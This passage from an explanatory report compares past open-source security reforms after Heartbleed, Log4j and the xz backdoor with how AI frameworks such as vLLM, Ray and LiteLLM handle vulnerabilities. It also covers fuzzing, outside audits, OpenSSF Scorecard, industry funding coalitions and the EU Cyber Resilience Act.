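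- In August 2015 it began testing changes automatically.
- In February 2016 it earned the initiative's Best Practices badge, which has 66 criteria. OpenSSL had met 62% of the requirements before Heartbleed.

Walden measured what happened next:

| Measure | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | 46 | 169 |
| People contributing per month | 7 | 21 |
| Unit tests | 42 (version 1.0.1) | 152 (version 1.1.1) |
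| Published vulnerabilities per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, 7 in 2017–2019 |
| Average severity out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 in 2014–2016, 4.2 in 2017–2019 |

The monthly figures come from a regression discontinuity, a method that fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

y = α + τD + β<sub>1</sub>(t − c) + β<sub>2</sub>D(t − c) + ε

Here y is the monthly measure, t is the month, c is the month of the event, D is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and ε is random variation. The sudden jump is τ, and the change in the trend is β<sub>2</sub>. For changes to the code, α was 46 and τ was 122. The method shows that activity jumped but can't identify the cause, because money, new developers, new rules and worldwide attention all arrived within months of each other, and Walden had no comparison with a similar project that had not had an event like Heartbleed.

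The rise in published vulnerabilities was mostly a good sign. Only 5 of the 91 found from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the larger team and outside researchers were mainly finding and fixing old flaws. Walden concludes that a low count may mean that nobody is looking. This also applies to AI software. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found 18 advisories for vLLM and only one each for several chat applications, but those counts do not show that the chat applications are safer.

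Matt Caswell, an OpenSSL developer, told SecurityWeek that nearly all the initial emergency funding had ended and that stable finances remained a challenge. The project found a lasting source of income only in 2020, when support contracts became its main business. By August 2023 it had just over 70 contracts and paid eight people to work full-time, according to OpenSSL (2023). The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reports that it has 21 staff and does not rely on donations. Staff paid by the project made half of all code changes in 2025 and did 72% of the reviews, according to OpenSSL's contributor statistics.

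That staff now has a much larger workload. According to the team, its security inbox had grown from about 9 reports and enquiries a month to about 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). At Robinson's figure of two to eight hours each, 70 a month would occupy one to three and a half people full-time, more than the paid staff of early 2014.

AI projects have copied the easier parts of this reform. vLLM, for example, has a written vulnerability policy, a named team and automated tests. OpenSSL's business model is harder to copy. Many of its first customers paid for fixes to version 1.0.2, which the project no longer supported for free, and others needed versions certified for government use. Developers of an AI framework that changes every two weeks would have to start maintaining old releases before they could sell fixes for them.

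### Log4j and the missing list of users

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record events. In 2021 a researcher found that it treated certain text in a recorded message as an instruction to fetch and run code from another computer. An attacker could enter that text anywhere a program might record it, such as in a login form. Ellis and Bollampalli, in *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, trace the flaw to an unremarkable update in 2013. A small group of volunteers maintained Log4j within the Apache Software Foundation, and attackers were exploiting the flaw while the volunteers worked on the fix.

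Distributing the fix was harder than writing it. Log4j was part of thousands of other packages, there was no list of the applications that contained it, and most users did not know whether they had it. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, according to its *CSRB Log4j Key Findings and Recommendations Summary*. The board called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in some systems for perhaps a decade or longer, as HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board Makes Security Hygiene, Software Ecosystem Recommendations* reports.

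The board found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Panel finds notorious Log4j internet bug did not lead to any "significant"...* It could have missed some, because many organisations do not record such attacks and few have to report them.

SiliconANGLE (2022) reports that the board also thought Apache had done many things right, including having an established development process. Log4j already had a foundation and a way to report flaws privately, but the board thought it had too little money and expert review.

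Large technology companies responded mainly through the existing Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and a new fund, Alpha-Omega. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have financed Alpha-Omega since its launch in February 2022, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The fund gives grants to projects and package registries, often to employ security staff. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on 14 projects and completed more than 60 audits and other engagements, according to OpenSSF.

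These figures measure activity but do not show whether users of the funded projects get fixes sooner or suffer fewer attacks. Nobody has studied Alpha-Omega as Walden studied OpenSSL.

The main remedy for hidden dependencies is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. With such lists, a company could have searched its applications for Log4j in minutes. But the lists can miss compiled libraries, which Python packages often contain without mentioning them in their published details. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation calls this problem "phantom dependencies" in a white paper listed in Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025). AI frameworks are especially prone to it because they rely heavily on compiled code. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues traced two of the 29 inference-framework flaws they studied to third-party packages and warn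 that scanners may miss dependencies of this kind.

AI projects have benefited directly from the post-Log4j funding. An audit programme that Alpha-Omega started in 2025 covers PyTorch and LangChain alongside older packages such as Requests, a Python library for web traffic. It also pays for "rapid security reviews" of more than 20 other projects, including NumPy and pandas, two data libraries that many AI programs use. A rapid review takes the reviewer and the project team less than a couple of hours each, so it can identify a missing policy or a risky setting but does not replace reading the code.

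### xz and the helpful stranger

xz is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone, as an unpaid hobby, when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021. In 2022, people with no other known history in open source complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and limited time. Tan gradually became a co-maintainer and was publishing releases by 2023.

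Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that let whoever held a secret key run commands on some Linux servers. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan hid most of it in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the downloadable release but not in the public source repository, so anyone who read only the repository could not see the whole attack.

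Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He found it on March 29, about five weeks after the first malicious release, when only test versions of the major Linux distributions had included it. Luck played a large part in the discovery, as it did when McMahon's computer ran out of memory after he installed LiteLLM.

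xz exposed a different weakness from OpenSSL's shortage of money. Collin needed a trustworthy colleague, and the attacker spent more than two years appearing to be one. A grant might have let him hire someone he knew, but an ordinary code audit in 2022 would have found nothing, because the backdoor did not exist yet.

The response has been less concrete than after Heartbleed. In April 2024, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation warned maintainers about strangers who press for control of a project, after OpenJS had received similar emails. Developers also paid more attention to building releases directly from the public source, and registries can now record when a release was built this way. No study has measured whether either step makes a takeover less likely, and successful takeovers would be hard to count.

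AI projects face a similar risk because fast-growing ones such as vLLM need many reviewers, so a capable newcomer can quickly become useful. Requiring two people to approve a release would have stopped Tan from publishing alone, provided the second person compared the package with the source. Such a rule did not stop the October attack on LiteLLM because the attacker had stolen two identities.

### Continuous fuzzing

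A fuzzer feeds a program many malformed inputs and checks for crashes. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them, so it gradually tests more of the program. OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers continuously on Google's computers for participating open-source projects, reports each crash privately to the maintainers, and checks whether later versions still crash.

The evidence for fuzzing is relatively good. Maintainers fixed 71% of the OSS-Fuzz reports in Lbath and colleagues' table within 90 days. Walden counted 16 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with a recorded discovery technique. Fuzzing found all 16, including 9 found by OSS-Fuzz. But people who find flaws by reading code may be less likely to name their method, so fuzzing's true share is probably lower.

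Fuzzing is best at finding memory errors and crashes in code that reads complicated data, so it suits inference frameworks, where crafted model files have repeatedly corrupted memory. It would not normally detect that a server has no password, as in Ray, or that a gateway accepts an unverified token, as in LiteLLM. It also did not expose the xz backdoor. In 2023, Tan had persuaded OSS-Fuzz's developers to test xz with a feature switched off, and the backdoor later used that feature.

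Few packages take part in OSS-Fuzz. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) reports that it covered 650 projects in July 2022, including 104 PyPI packages and 50 npm packages. Google's list has since included llama.cpp as well as TensorFlow. Someone who knows the code has to write a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to the right function.

### Outside audits

In an audit, outside specialists spend days or weeks looking for flaws in part of a project's code. Audits of OpenSSL had useful but modest results. The 2016 audit reported two possible ways for an attacker to run code and two possible ways to crash the software, but only one published OpenSSL vulnerability is credited to the auditors. A later audit found two ways to crash version 1.1.1 before its release, so the developers could fix them before any user was at risk. Alpha-Omega has since paid for another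 audit, according to the OpenSSL Foundation (2024).

Auditors reported 14 findings in PyPI's second audit, in 2026, of which 2 were high severity, 1 medium, 7 low and 4 informational. PyPI (2026) says its staff ranked the findings by severity and difficulty of exploitation, then fixed 12. They left two low-risk problems in place because repairs would take a lot of work. The fixes benefit users of every AI framework on PyPI.

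AI projects have begun to commission audits of their own. In January and February 2026, Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch, the part of PyTorch that runs models on phones and other small devices, for OSTIF, a non-profit that organises such audits. The engineers focused on how the software loads model files and manages memory.

But an audit goes out of date as the code changes. At June's rate, vLLM's developers would merge almost 4,000 changes during a two-month audit, while OpenSSL's developers made about 4,600 in all of 2025. Auditors of a framework that changes quickly can help more by examining the parts that rarely change, such as the rules for who may connect, and by writing tests that run on every later version.

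### What a security score measures

OpenSSF Scorecard is a program that checks a project's repository for good habits. In the 2022 version it had 18 checks, such as whether the project has a security policy, whether someone reviews changes and whether the build service has more permissions than it needs. Each check i gives a score s<sub>i</sub> from 0 to 10 and has a weight w<sub>i</sub> of 10, 7.5, 5 or 2.5, depending on the risk. The overall score is the weighted average:

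S = Σ w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

If a project got 10 for safe build instructions (weight 10) and 0 for having no security policy (weight 5), and nothing else counted, its overall score would be 100 / 15, or about 6.7.

Zahan and colleagues collected scores for about 832,000 npm packages and 191,000 PyPI packages in May 2022. The table shows the share that scored at least 1 on some of the checks:

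| Check | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| No known unfixed vulnerabilities | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Someone reviews changes | 30.8% | 34.8% |
| Actively maintained | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| Rules protect the main code branch | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Has a security policy | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The nearly perfect result for known vulnerabilities probably reflects how few people had examined these packages. Other results were unreliable too. Empty repositories scored 10 for safe build instructions because they contained no build instructions, and Scorecard counted fuzzing only if a project used OSS-Fuzz. Zahan and colleagues checked 50 packages by hand and found 11 whose instructions for reporting flaws were in places Scorecard did not scan.

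Even so, most packages in older ecosystems have no security policy. OpenSSL and curl are exceptions, so comparing AI frameworks only with them would idealise the past. A new AI tool with a SECURITY.md file is ahead of about 97% of the packages in the 2022 study on that one measure.

A security policy file may by itself be weak evidence that a project is secure. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong et al., 2025) compared 679 PyPI projects, each with at least one published advisory. The 303 projects with a policy averaged 5.93 on Scorecard, compared with 3.95 for the others. They were better maintained, protected their branches more often and were more likely to update their dependencies automatically. But the two groups scored almost the same on the check for known unfixed vulnerabilities, averaging 7.45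 with a policy and 7.43 without.

Active, well-staffed teams probably both write security policies and follow the other practices that Scorecard rewards, so adding a policy file to a neglected project would not make it safer. Outsiders also ignore policies. Kancharoendee and colleagues found 787 security issues posted publicly in 58 projects that had already asked for private reports.

OpenSSF now scans and scores a million projects every week. It warns that very different security practices can produce the same overall score, and recommends looking at individual checks. A company assessing an AI gateway might care mostly about the build service's permissions and hardly at all about whether contributors come from several organisations.

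### Automated checks in AI projects

Up to June 2025, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues saw no security checks in the automated build and test workflows of the AI projects they studied. They recommend testing for injection attacks, scanning dependencies whenever these change, and showing developers known flaws before they merge code.

Their observation covers 13 projects and does not prove that nobody was checking. OSS-Fuzz runs on Google's computers, and maintainers can switch on Dependabot in GitHub's settings, so a project can use either without listing it in its own workflow files. Practice has also changed since then, and LiteLLM's build service, for example, was running the Trivy scanner by March 2026. The attack through Trivy showed that security tools, like other outside programs, need a fixed version and as few permissions as possible.

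DocsGPT, an application in Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' sample, later joined GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, as did LangChain, ONNX (a standard format for exchanging models) and the agent OpenClaw. The fund's fourth session gave $10,000 to each of 50 projects, 12 of which GitHub classed as AI or related software. The maintainers received three weeks of training in topics such as threat models and AI security, with check-ins after six and twelve months, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*.

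OpenClaw's maintainers wrote a plan for handling incidents and checked their build workflows. Nasiko, an agent platform, tightened control of its dependencies after a supply-chain problem. These accounts come from the maintainers and GitHub, and GitHub does not compare the projects with others that received no help. The funding is also small, since $10,000 would buy one 40-hour week at OpenSSL's 2014 consulting rate. The training may matter more, because a team can reuse a threat model or an incident plan for years.

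### Foundation hosting and the coalitions of 2026

vLLM, Ray and DeepSpeed, a training library, joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2025. Safetensors, the format that cannot store executable code, followed in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). Hosting gives a project a neutral owner, so one company cannot easily take over its name or abandon it, and it gives members a place to pay for shared work.

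Joining a foundation does not automatically give a project reviewers. Log4j, for example, had been an Apache project for years when its flaw was discovered. To judge whether hosting has improved a project's security, a user can ask whether the foundation pays anyone to handle security reports and who would take over if the main company left.

AI companies have also begun to pay for the security of open-source software in general. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That would employ about 60 experienced engineers for one year, assuming each costs $200,000. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing, but that OpenSSF could help maintainers process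 the resulting reports.

Five larger groupings followed between May and July, as Poireault describes:

| Initiative | Launched by | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | June |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance | June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | June |
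| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia | July |

All five aim to speed up repairs, partly with AI. Chainguard's head of security told Poireault that banks had used AI models to find flaws in open-source code that the banks were not equipped to fix. Lightwell has $5 billion in backing, about 400 times the March grants, but it is meant to protect the package versions that Red Hat's business customers run. People who install a chat application from GitHub may benefit little from that money unless Red Hat's fixes also reach the original projects.

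The US government also launched a programme in July, Gold Eagle, to create a clearing house for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Poireault wrote in early September, when the oldest of these efforts was about four months old. OpenSSL's new team took ten months to begin its main code clean-up, so lasting results from the coalitions were unlikely by then. Counting the fixes that original maintainers accept would be a better test of the coalitions than counting members or flaws found. Coordination could help sooner by reducing duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that duplicate AI-assisted reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

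### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The earlier reforms were voluntary. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation that entered into force on December 10, 2024, makes some of them a legal duty for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. These companies, which the act calls manufacturers, must:

- assess the security risks of a product and sell it without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings;
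- provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter;
- keep a software bill of materials and have a policy for coordinated disclosure;
- check the outside components they use, including open-source ones, and tell a component's maintainers about any flaw they find in it;
- warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

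The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and most of the others apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that do not sell a project's software but give it sustained support for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. It does not face fines. The article on stewards applies from December 2027. The PyTorch Foundation, or its parent, the Linux Foundation, appears to be the steward of PyTorch, vLLM and Ray.

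A company that sells a paid edition of an AI gateway would probably count as the manufacturer of that edition. The five-year update duty would then be hard to reconcile with release lines that last about four weeks, although the company could meet it by moving customers to newer versions for free. A volunteer who publishes a chat application and earns no money from it has no duties under the act. A company that builds that application into a product must check it, deal with its flaws, and share any fix it writes with the volunteer. The act could therefore bring small projects more help, but also more questionnaires and reports from companies trying to comply.

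### How far the comparison with OpenSSL holds

The leading AI frameworks already have corporate backers, so the usual lesson of Heartbleed, that companies should pay for the software they depend on, may not address what these projects lack. A larger budget would not necessarily have persuaded Ray's developers to add authentication sooner, and LiteLLM's staff could have revoked the leaked key in minutes at almost no cost.

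The older reforms were also slow. OpenSSL took 22 months to earn its badge and about six years to find a steady income, even though its flaw had alarmed much of the internet and, for a while, every backer wanted to help it. AI frameworks change so quickly that much of the code an audit examined could be gone before a reform that long was complete.

AI projects can adopt existing remedies. A team can copy a vulnerability policy in an afternoon, join OSS-Fuzz and use GitHub's private reporting form. OpenSSL's developers had to write their first policy in the middle of a crisis, when the project was almost 16 years old. vLLM's maintainers set up advance notice for distributors about two years after their first release.

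The comparison is much closer for small AI tools. An application written by one or two people can spread within months to companies that have never spoken to them. OpenSSL spread in the same way, but over many years. The developers may have no income from the application, no second reviewer and no plan for handling a serious security report. They are also exposed to the kind of approach that worked on Collin, because they are likely to welcome an offer of help when hundreds of strangers are asking for new features.

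Small AI tools are harder to rescue than OpenSSL was. The Core Infrastructure Initiative could begin with three obviously important projects, but there are thousands of small AI tools, and nobody can be sure which will matter next year. Funders tend to choose well-known projects, such as LangChain and PyTorch in Alpha-Omega's audits. Download counts and bills of materials could help them find lesser-known tools that many companies have installed. Small AI tools are often easier to replace than OpenSSL, which was built into more than a billion phones. Users can often switch to another chat application in a day, provided the author tells them that nobody is fixing the old one.
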